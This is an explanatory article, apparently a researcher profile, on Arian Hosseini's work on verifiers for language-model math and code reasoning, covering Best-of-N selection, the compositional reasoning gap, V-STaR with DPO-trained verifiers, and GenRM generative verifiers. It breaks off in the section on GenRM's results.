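# Arian Hosseini on training verifiers for language model reasoning

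## Who Arian Hosseini is and why model answers need checking

Arian Hosseini is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He works on verifiers, which are language models trained to judge whether another model's solution to a problem is correct. Between 2018 and 2024 he published from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. The papers listed on his site run from a 2018 study of commonsense knowledge to V-STaR, a method that trains a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. He co-wrote all of them, most often with Aaron Courville and Alessandro Sordoni.

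During an internship at Google, he worked on *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which introduced GenRM, a verifier that outputs its verdict as text. He was responsible for the comparison systems, including older kinds of verifiers that output only a number. He has since moved to Google DeepMind, which *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) lists as his only affiliation.

### Sampling many answers and keeping one

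A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. One model, the generator, can therefore write several different solutions to a problem. The verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this method Best-of-k or Best-of-N, where k or N is the number of solutions, and they often call the verifier a reward model.

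For mathematical reasoning, the design goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. Other researchers had already ranked samples for collaborative storytelling in 2020, and another group was trying something similar on word problems at the same time as Cobbe and colleagues. Cobbe and colleagues added a separate verifier for solutions in ordinary language, and a test set, GSM8K, that the field still uses. GSM8K holds 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, the test set usually used alongside it, consists of high-school competition problems and is much harder.

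Models solve such problems by writing a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that come before the final answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to output only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But one early mistake in the chain spoils everything after it, and the models of 2021 had no way to go back and correct themselves.

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Suppose a generator writes ten solutions. Five treat a batch as one dozen and get 3, four get 6, and one makes a division error and gets 8. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved when the generator gives a single, unchecked answer, and on this problem it would be right four times in ten. Self-consistency samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer without using a verifier,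 so it would return 3. Best-of-10 returns the solution that a verifier scores highest, so it gives 6 if the verifier ranks any of the four correct solutions first, and a wrong answer otherwise.

To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, which means they trained it further on examples of the task, in this case the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made the model's solutions too similar, and a verifier is of little use when all the candidates share a mistake. This model, the generator, then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone and trained a second model, the verifier, on these outcome labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator again wrote 100 solutions per problem,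 and the system kept the one the verifier scored highest.

With enough training data, the verifier raised scores about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, but it didn't help when the training set was small. A small verifier worked well with a large generator. The researchers took this as a hint that the verifier may rely more on coarse cues than on following the argument. Scores rose until the generator wrote about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores very highly.

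Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can assign them, but they are noisy. Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning and are still marked correct. Reference answers can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems are broken, yet one of the three sample problems they print is. In that problem, six guests drink a total of 9 + 8 + 5 sodas out of 36, which leaves 14, but the reference solution subtracts an extra 3 and gives 11, so a generator that solved the problem properly would be marked incorrect.

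Mostly sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a stronger model's solutions, all of which had wrong final answers. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored higher on MATH after this training than after training on correct solutions written by humans. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong solutions contain valid steps, and that text from a language model is easier for the small model to learn from because it is closer to what the small model would write itself. That similarity would help even if the steps were wrong, so the result doesn't show how much of the reasoning in the wrong solutions was good.

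### Earlier studies: learned rewards, negation and composition

Hosseini's first work on a learned judge involved an agent in a grid world, not a large language model. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018; presented at ICLR 2019), the agent had to follow instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Normally somebody has to program a test of success for every kind of instruction. The paper replaced these tests with a trained reward model, which takes an instruction and a picture of the grid and outputs the probability that the grid fulfils the instruction. The model's positive examples came from a fixed set of instructions paired with finished arrangements, and its negative examples came from the agent's own attempts. The agent earned a reward whenever the probability exceeded one half, and the agent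 and the reward model trained at the same time.

As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but this scheme still labels them as failures and so trains the reward model on wrong labels. The remedy was to rank the attempts by the reward model's own score and discard the top ones as probable successes. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% worked best; with a larger share, training started faster but performance decayed after 100 to 200 million steps. With this remedy, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on a task with 990 possible instructions, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true, hand-programmed reward. The method needed more than 100,000 examples for its best result, and reached 60% with 8,000. The instructions also came from a small artificial grammar, which is very different from free natural language.

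Checking text requires telling a true sentence from a false one that looks nearly the same, and the language models of the time were bad at that. BERT, a model that fills in blanks, often gave "Havana" both for what the capital of Cuba is and for what it is not. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used grammatical rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia. They placed each original sentence before its negation, as context, and trained BERT to lower the probability of the word that would make the negated sentence contradict the original. The penalty for that word is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives it. This is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p nears 1.

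The mean error rate on negated statements of fact fell from 9% to 4%, while accuracy on ordinary statements stayed about the same. The gain carried over unevenly to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on examples with negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5% in the smallest dataset, but by less than two points in the two large ones. The authors suspect that fine-tuning on so much data overwrote what the model had learned about negation.

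*On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (2022), which Hosseini wrote with Ankit Vani, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Sordoni and Courville, is about composition, the ability to put familiar parts together in new ways. According to the abstract on Mila's site, they tested four families of models (OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex) on three datasets for semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into formal expressions. Each model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and had no further training. The examples came either from the same part of the dataset as the test question or from a part with different combinations. Models did worse in the second case, but the relative loss tended to be smaller for larger models.

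### The reasoning gap

Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. By 2024, even cheap models such as GPT-4o mini scored above 90%. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether those models could also solve two GSM8K problems in a row.

They built 1,200 pairs out of GSM8K test questions. In each pair, the answer to the first question becomes a number, X, in the second. The first question in one pair is about 27 unicorns. A third of them, or 9, are in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so X is 6. In the second question, Peter's locker is X cubic inches and a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48. Neither question is harder than an ordinary GSM8K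 question. They chose the pairs so that the second question's new answer was a positive whole number close to its original answer, and calculated the new answer by running a program version of the solution. They also had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt each altered question 16 times, and checked a question by hand if fewer than four attempts agreed with the calculated answer.

Every model took three tests: the original questions, the altered questions with the number filled in, and the pairs. If S1 and S2 are its accuracies on the first and second questions taken separately, and S_comp its accuracy on the pairs, then

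reasoning gap = S_comp − S1 × S2

The product is the share of pairs a model should solve if mistakes on the two questions are independent. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 90% of the first questions and 88% of the second should solve about 79% of the pairs (0.90 × 0.88). If it solves only 60%, the gap is −0.19, or 19 fewer pairs per hundred than expected.

Most models had a clear gap, and the cheap ones had the largest. In each of four model families, a cheap model scored about the same as an expensive one on GSM8K, or slightly lower, but its gap was 2 to 12 times as large. Specialised training in mathematics did not eliminate the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but under 60% of the grade-school pairs.

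An experiment with Gemma2 27B suggests how such a profile can arise. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K training problems, once with human solutions and once with its own correct ones. Both kinds of training improved pair scores for up to 100 steps, but by 400 steps pair scores had dropped while GSM8K scores kept rising. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had a similar effect on small models, with big gains on GSM8K and much smaller ones on the pairs. In larger models this pattern mostly disappeared or reversed.

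Most models scored about the same on GSM8K questions with a changed number as on the originals. Models reciting answers from their training data should have scored lower on the altered questions, because the memorised answers no longer fit. The authors concluded that leakage of GSM8K questions into the training data was not a major concern. The result is good evidence against memorised answers but weaker evidence against familiarity with the questions, since the altered versions keep the wording and the method of solution, and the authors suspect that some models had grown too used to the GSM8K format.

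They then looked at the two questions in each pair separately. Several models failed first questions in a pair that they could solve alone, even though the first question does not depend on the second. In the outputs, they found that models made small omissions, such as overlooking the word "each" or skipping a multiplication that "per month" called for. They call this distraction by the extra text. Next they took only the pairs in which a model had answered the first question correctly, so it only had to put in X and solve the second. Accuracy on the second question was still lower than when the same model answered it alone. Putting an unrelated first question in the prompt did little harm. Accuracy fell mainly when the second question needed the first one's answer, so a longer prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

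These errors are a problem for anyone who relies on a model's benchmark score. The solutions are fluent and nearly right, and no one can tell from an average above 90% which ones are missing a step, so a person or a program has to check each answer.

### Composition in newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and models have become much more capable since. The most detailed later test is from September 2026. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, break competition-style problems into milestones, which are intermediate goals with their own answers. Six models then tried each milestone on its own. They also tried the full problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the list plus all the milestone answers. Each model had eight attempts at each task and needed only one success. A program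 graded the attempts.

A problem counts as a composition gap when a model solves every milestone alone but still fails the full problem at every level of help. This criterion is stricter than the one from 2024 because the model has the intermediate answers. Composition gaps occurred on 33% to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, and were the most common kind of failure for all six models.

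Those percentages need some discounting. Wang and colleagues selected the problems by running a base version of Qwen3-8B and keeping those where it failed the whole problem but solved its parts, so the figures describe a stress test, not mathematics in general. Grading errors also inflate them. After GPT-5.5 reviewed the cases and removed the suspect ones, 24% to 37% remained, and some of those came from milestone lists that left out a necessary step. The researchers also retested 18 problems they had labelled by hand as true failures of composition. Given all the milestone answers, a different model of similar size solved 16 of them at least once, and five of the 18 turned out to have defective reference answers.

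The effect exists, but its size is uncertain. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, yet when given the answers to both, it failed the full problem all eight times. Given the same material, gpt-oss-20b, a somewhat larger model, solved the full problem in six of eight attempts. The largest model on the panel was DeepSeek-V3.1, and the panel included no frontier models from late 2026.

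In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Stern and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to GPT-5 and to a task outside mathematics. They gave models content moderation policies of 6 to 21 clauses and asked whether a message broke the rules. They compared letting a model do everything with letting it judge the clauses while a logic program combined the verdicts. The gap between the two was large in small models and narrower in strong ones, and it widened as policies grew more complex. This fits the earlier results from 2022 and 2024, in which bigger or costlier models mostly did better. On a harder task, producing as many as possible of the clause combinations that a policy allows, GPT-5 missed over 99% of the combinations that the logic program could list. But that task requires exhaustive search, which is much harder than carrying one answer over into the next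 step.

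## Training a verifier on right and wrong solutions: V-STaR

A verifier needs examples of mistakes to learn from, and language models make many. But the usual way to train a model on its own solutions was to keep the ones with the right answer and delete the rest. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the deleted solutions as training data for a verifier.

### What earlier methods threw away

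The name V-STaR refers to STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a solution to each training problem, fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right final answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. They assumed that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which leads to a wrong one. The process stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training data. For those problems, they showed the model the answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and left the answer out of the prompt when they trained on the result. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% this way, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times its size. STaR still discarded the model's wrong solutions.

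Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses one round with many samples. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They removed those with a wrong answer or wrong arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, about 61 of the 100 were correct, and these contained only about five distinct lists. Training on the solutions they kept raised the model's GSM8K score from 41.6% to 47.5%. The model got the other 39 or so wrong even though it had already trained on these problems, and those solutions went unused. The share of wrong solutions is often larger on harder tasks.

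### The training loop

V-STaR starts from a pretrained model, which the researchers fine-tune on the human-written solutions in the training set. The resulting model, G_SFT, is the first generator and writes 16 solutions to each training problem. A program then labels each solution as correct or incorrect by checking the final answer in mathematics and running tests in programming. Correct solutions go into the generator's training data, and all solutions go into the verifier's training data with their labels. Both sets also include the human-written solutions, which count as correct.

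The researchers then fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the enlarged generator data and sample another 16 solutions per problem. After three rounds, they have 48 solutions to each problem. They train the verifier only once, after the final round, on everything they have collected. At test time, the final generator writes candidate solutions and the verifier ranks them.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier only on solutions from one fixed generator. In V-STaR, the generator improves between rounds, so its later mistakes should be harder to spot and more useful as training examples.

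### Direct preference optimization

To train the verifier, Hosseini and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed for fitting language models to human preferences. Developers had typically trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then used reinforcement learning to increase the language model's reward, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be recovered from the model that best balances the two. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under the starting model. The extra term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on the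 pairs, without a separate reward model.

In V-STaR, each pair consists of a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect solution y⁻ to the same problem x. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where r(x, y) = β log [ V(y|x) / G_SFT(y|x) ]

V(y|x) is the probability that the verifier assigns to the full text of the solution, and G_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the verifier's starting model assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the verifier closer to its starting model.

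In one GSM8K problem in the paper, Andy walks 50 metres to school, returns home and then goes to the market, 140 metres in total. The task is to find the distance from his house to the market. The correct solution subtracts both school trips and gets 40 metres, while the incorrect one subtracts only one and gets 90. If β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the correct solution and −3 for the incorrect one, their rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The difference is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios are zero. Each training step makes the correct solution more likely relative to the incorrect one, with the largest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

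Any correct solution to a problem can be paired with any incorrect one, so 10 correct and 6 incorrect solutions allow 60 pairs. If the generator solves a problem every time, that problem provides no pairs and the verifier learns nothing from it.

At test time, however, Hosseini and colleagues ranked solutions by the probability V(y|x) rather than the reward r, and the two can disagree. Suppose the starting model gave Andy's correct solution a log-probability of −40 and the incorrect one −30. With the same log-ratios, the verifier's values are −38 and −33. The correct solution has the higher reward, but the incorrect one has the higher probability and would be ranked first. Ranking by probability also favours short solutions, since each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Dividing by G_SFT would remove much of this effect. The paper contains no comparison of the two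 rankings, so it's unclear whether the reward would have worked better.

### Measuring Best-of-k

Researchers had usually estimated Best-of-k accuracy by drawing k solutions at random, checking the verifier's top choice and averaging over several repeats. This is slow and noisy. Hosseini and colleagues instead give a formula for the exact average over every possible draw from a fixed set of N solutions:

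Best-of-k = [ 1 / C(N, k) ] × Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ, summed over i from 0 to N − k

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The solutions are sorted by verifier score from highest to lowest, starting at i = 0, and αᵢ is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 if not. Solution i is the top choice when it is in the draw and the other k − 1 solutions all rank below it, which happens in C(N − i − 1, k − 1) draws. The formula assumes no two scores are equal.

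For example, a verifier might rank four solutions in the order right, wrong, right, wrong. With k = 2, the top solution is chosen in three of the six possible pairs and the third in one, so Best-of-2 is (3 + 1)/6 = 4/6, or 67%. Pass@1 is 1/2, because half the solutions are right. A perfect ranking (right, right, wrong, wrong) would give a Best-of-2 of 5/6, and no verifier could do better, because one of the six pairs contains only wrong solutions.

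### What the experiments found

The experiments used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA, two open model families from Meta. The training problems came from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. For each test problem, the generator produced 128 solutions, which the researchers used to calculate Best-of-64.

V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher than earlier self-training and verification methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. Part of this gain comes from extra sampling, because the self-training baseline gave one unchecked answer while V-STaR chose among 64. Extra sampling also partly explains why the 7-billion-parameter system beat LLaMA2 70B on GSM8K.

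A fairer comparison is with a version that sampled the same number of solutions per training problem, 48, but drew them all from the first generator. It also chose among 64 candidates at test time. The three-round version beat it by about the same margin at every k, so collecting data in rounds helped by itself. On MBPP, the verifier improved more from round to round than the generator did. A fourth round added only 0.3 points.

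Accuracy levelled off from about k = 16, so most of the benefit needs far fewer than 64 candidates. On GSM8K, V-STaR also beat self-consistency, though its lead began to shrink slightly beyond 64. In one problem, Wendi gives each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day and has already served 15 and 25 cups. The most common answer for the last meal was 2 cups, which is the 40 cups already served divided by the 20 chickens. The verifier chose a solution that subtracted those 40 cups from the daily total of 60 and got 20.

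The researchers also tested the trained models on problems from other sources. Models trained on MBPP improved on HumanEval, another programming test, and models trained on GSM8K improved on MATH problems. But the MATH test used only 150 problems, all from the dataset's easiest level, with numerical answers and no mathematical typesetting in the question. With so few problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about four points. The results show some transfer to similar problems from another source, but the tests didn't cover hard competition mathematics.

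Two further experiments tested whether the verifier could help the generator. In the first, the researchers trained a verifier in every round and used it to choose which correct solutions to train the generator on. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept the eight correct ones with the highest scores. On MBPP, this gave 53.2% for Best-of-64 and 46.3% for Pass@1, not a substantial gain. They didn't try it on other tasks.

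Hosseini and his coauthors also used the verifier to generate solutions, since it is a language model. Its ability to solve GSM8K problems began to decline after a small number of training updates, while its ability to rank solutions rose sharply within 2,000 updates. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the right and wrong solutions. The loss can fall even when both solutions become less likely, as long as the wrong one's likelihood falls more. A system trained this way therefore needs a separate generator.

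### Is DPO better than a classifier?

Hosseini and colleagues also concluded that DPO trains better verifiers than the older method of training a classifier that outputs only a number (a discriminative verifier). With the same training data, the classifier stopped making good use of candidates beyond 4 on GSM8K, and did worse than the DPO verifier with more than 16 candidates on MBPP.

This comparison is narrow. To save computation, the researchers trained both verifiers with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. The classifier may have been undertrained. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier of the same general kind and found that scores rose until about 400 candidates, so a limit of 4 is not typical of the method. In the later GenRM study, DPO verifiers did worse than discriminative ones.

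Separate reward models also did better in studies of human preferences. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared them with the reward that DPO learns. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but across five tests on unfamiliar data DPO's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), researchers trained both kinds on the same summarisation data in the same order. DPO was less accurate on new pairs across three model sizes and four random seeds. One difference they mention is that an ordinary reward model's loss applies only to the final token of a response, while DPO's applies to every token.

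The gap was larger in *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on varied preferences. A DPO model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response 55% of the time, while a dedicated reward model of the same size did so 68% of the time. Their training data differed, so this is weaker evidence. All three studies test preferences and use the reward, while V-STaR judges correctness and ranks solutions by plain probability. But together with the GenRM result, they leave little support for a general advantage of DPO.

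### Right answers from wrong steps

V-STaR labels a solution correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, give an example from MATH. The problem asks for the probability that the numbers on three dice have a product of 180. The only possibility is one 5 and two 6s, which can fall in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. A model instead gave 1, 3 and 6 as the only possible numbers and listed three orders. Those numbers have a product of 18 and can fall in six orders, but the model's answer was still 1/72.

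V-STaR trains the generator to imitate a solution like this and the verifier to prefer it. A careful solution with a mistake in the last line becomes a dispreferred example for the verifier, and DPO lowers the probability of its whole text, including the valid steps. The test scores don't show the damage because they are also based only on final answers.

Bansal and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of right-answer solutions whose reasoning is wrong. They rated 50 solutions from each model by hand and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 500. In the hand ratings, the rate for Gemma2 9B was 7% higher than for the larger Gemma2 27B on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. If these are percentage points, the MATH difference is only three or four solutions out of 50, but Gemini's ratings showed a similar trend. Rates were much lower on GSM8K than on MATH, so V-STaR's mathematical training data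 was probably cleaner than the MATH examples suggest. Chandra and colleagues also checked ten right-answer MATH solutions from each of two models and found wrong reasoning in four from Gemma2 27B and two from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These samples are too small for a reliable rate, but they show that the problem isn't rare.

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) steered self-training towards harder problems, which the model seldom solved, and false positives rose by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o.

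### How much flawed reasoning hurts

Bansal and colleagues mainly studied whether a smaller, weaker model or a larger, stronger one produces better training data with the same amount of computation. The computation needed to write a word is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so Gemma2 9B can write three solutions with the computation Gemma2 27B uses for one. At the smaller of two computation budgets, the 9B model's solutions covered 11% more of the MATH problems and included 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but also more false positives.

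The researchers kept the solutions with right answers and fine-tuned three models on them. On MATH, data from the weaker model gave better results in every case, even when training the 27B model. As judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the resulting models were no more likely to reach right answers by wrong reasoning. In this experiment, the benefit of having more solutions, and more varied ones, outweighed the harm from the extra flawed ones.

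The advantage depended partly on having reference answers. Without any filter, over 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong answers. When a language model filtered the solutions, about 25% of those left were wrong, and data from the stronger Gemma model was then slightly better. With Gemini models, data from the cheaper model was still better.

Chandra and colleagues also ran their experiments with wrong-answer training data on tests other than MATH. The table gives the highest score a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached during training. Gemma2 27B generated the solutions for the last two columns.

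| Test | Human solutions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown | none available | 36% | 16% |

The GSM8K result comes from just 594 training examples of each kind. In Countdown, the task is to reach a target number using each given number exactly once. Wrong answers were much less useful there, probably because a single bad step spoils the whole attempt.

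Part of the advantage over human solutions comes from style. When Gemma2 27B paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the small model's MATH score rose from 17% to 20%. To measure the effect of bad reasoning, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma2 27B write deliberately absurd solutions, such as one that multiplies a number of lemons by its own square root, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. The small model scored 18% when a quarter of the data was absurd, 14% when half was, and 8% when all of it was. It scored 12% before any training, so training only on absurd solutions made it worse.

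These results support V-STaR's premise that wrong solutions contain useful information. They also point to a problem with its labels, because many of the solutions it teaches the verifier to reject are mostly sound. The researchers checked ten wrong-answer solutions from the Qwen model, and seven had only minor problems. But both studies trained generators, and a verifier may tolerate bad labels less well, because it has to tell flawed solutions from sound ones, whereas a generator can pick up a good habit from a flawed solution. Bansal and colleagues left the effect on verifiers to future work.

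### Later self-training

V-STaR's method of training the generator, which is to sample solutions and train on the correct ones, is now common. Koh and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, included such a stage. Later researchers have mostly changed how they check the solutions or what the verifier does.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, added automatic checks of the steps. A program recalculates the arithmetic, looks for quantities that change without explanation and rejects impossible values such as a negative number of people. On GSM8K, these checks removed about 34% of the solutions with right answers. Over five rounds, a small Qwen model improved from 80.5% to 91.0%, compared with 85.8% when it was trained on every solution with a right answer. Zhang also used DPO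 to train the model to prefer solutions that passed the checks to right-answer solutions that failed them, but this added only 0.2 points.

The checks are rough and must reject some sound solutions, though Zhang calls the rejected ones lucky guesses. They also miss errors of meaning. The arithmetic is right in Andy's incorrect solution (140 − 50 = 90) and in the final sum of the dice solution. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, more than half of the invalid chains of thought passed every check of form and arithmetic. They failed only when a program compared them with how the quantities in the problem depend on one another.

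Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, changed the verifier's role to writing feedback that the generator uses to revise its solution. They argue that final-answer labels can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where the flaw is. A model that can't find a flaw on its own often can when it sees a reference solution. They therefore trained the verifier, which doesn't see the reference, to imitate the feedback that the same model writes when it does.

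They then trained the generator with this verifier in the loop, as V-STaR had tried to do. On mathematics problems that the original model, Qwen3-8B, solved less than a fifth of the time, the generator's first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, without a verifier at test time. More ordinary training gave no gain. In V-STaR the verifier only chose among solutions already known to be right, whereas here the generator practised correcting its mistakes. That practice seems to matter more than the quality of the verifier. When the generator criticised its own work, its first-attempt accuracy on all the test problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when it trained with a trained verifier.

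## Training a verifier to write out its check: GenRM

V-STaR's verifier and the older classifiers are language models, but they score a solution without first reasoning in text. *Generative Verifiers*, released in August 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, introduced GenRM, a verifier that writes out its reasoning first. The paper's conference slides state the hypothesis behind GenRM: "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

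Lunjun Zhang led the project and ran almost all of the experiments. The comparison between GenRM and the discriminative and DPO verifiers depends partly on how well Hosseini trained those baselines.

### From a single word to a written check

The simplest version, the direct verifier, reads a problem x, a solution y and a question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word:

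r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The verifier learns to predict "Yes" as the next word after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives the right word. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.22 when the solution is correct and 1.61 when it isn't.

A discriminative verifier has almost the same loss as GenRM. Both output a number between 0 and 1, and training raises that number for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. The discriminative verifier computes the number from a special token added for the purpose, while GenRM uses words already in the model's vocabulary.

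Since GenRM's verdict is ordinary text, the same model can learn to check solutions and to write them. The joint loss is

loss = L(checking) + λ × L(solving)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the verdicts and any reasoning before them, and the second measures how badly it predicts correct solutions. If λ is 0, the model learns only to check solutions. The researchers set λ to 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for two word-puzzle tasks.

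The full version, GenRM-CoT, writes a chain of thought before its verdict. After the prompt "Let's verify step by step", it writes a check v, and only then answers the question:

r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, v, I)

A written check can itself contain mistakes. But the verifier draws its words at random, so it can check the same solution several times in different ways. The final score is the average over K checks:

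r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I), summed over i from 1 to K

Suppose four checks of a flawed solution give "Yes" probabilities of 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. The first check missed the error and the other three found it. The average is 1.20/4 = 0.30, so a sound solution with a score of 0.80 would rank above the flawed one, whereas it would have ranked below with only the first check. The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. Most experiments used 32 checks per solution (K = 32). A discriminative verifier can't benefit from repetition because it returns the same number every time.

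### Where the training checks come from

GenRM-CoT needs examples of written checks to learn from. A program could write perfect ones for the word puzzles, but for GSM8K the researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also wrote the solutions.

The obvious method, asking the model to check solutions whose labels are known and keeping the checks with the right verdict, lets in many bad checks. There are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose the model understands 40 solutions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. The filter keeps the 40 good checks and about 30 lucky guesses, so over 40% of the training examples would contain worthless reasoning.

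The researchers therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which was any model-written solution to the same problem that reached the right final answer. Mistakes are much easier to find next to a correct solution. The researchers then dropped the checks with the wrong verdict. If half or more of the checks on a solution disagreed with its label, they dropped that solution too, because the label might be wrong.

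The verifier's training examples don't include the reference solution, so it learns to write the check from only the problem and the solution it is checking, which are all it has at test time. Wu and Raghunathan later trained their feedback-writing verifier similarly.

The references affected the verifier's style. In many of its checks, it writes "Expected Answer" beside a step, as Gemini did, although it has no answer to copy. It has to work out the step itself, so its check is partly a new attempt at the problem.

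In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The bundle therefore costs $16, which makes the total $26 and the saving $34. One solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8, so it gets a total of $18 and a saving of $42. Hosseini and his coauthors found the same kind of mistake in their study of the reasoning gap.

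The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated the price of the bundle, marked the step as incorrect and gave an average score of 0.0015. In another example, the discriminative verifier scored a correct solution 0.04, while GenRM-CoT's printed check marked it as correct.

Some of the printed checks reach the right verdict without finding the real mistake. In one problem, John is 28 and was twice Jim's age when the Digimon franchise launched 20 years ago. John was 8 then and Jim was 4, so Jim is now 24. The solution being checked sets up the wrong equation and gets 44. GenRM-CoT's check marks that equation as correct and marks only the last line as wrong, giving 24 as the expected answer there. The verdict is still "No", and a Best-of-N test measures only the verdict.

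### How much GenRM helps

For the main GSM8K test, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a 9-billion-parameter verifier from Google's open Gemma family chose one. The researchers also tried the verifier on 500 MATH problems, with 32 solutions each, although it had trained only on grade-school problems. The word puzzles involved either sorting a list of words alphabetically or joining the words' last letters. The verifiers for these puzzles trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on longer ones.

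Compared with one unchecked answer, Best-of-N with GenRM-CoT raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, and from 5% to 45.3% on the word puzzles. Part of the gain comes from having many solutions to choose from, so any reasonable verifier would have produced some of it.

Its advantage over a discriminative verifier is much smaller. The table shows results on four mathematics sets from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Both verifiers had again trained only on grade-school problems.

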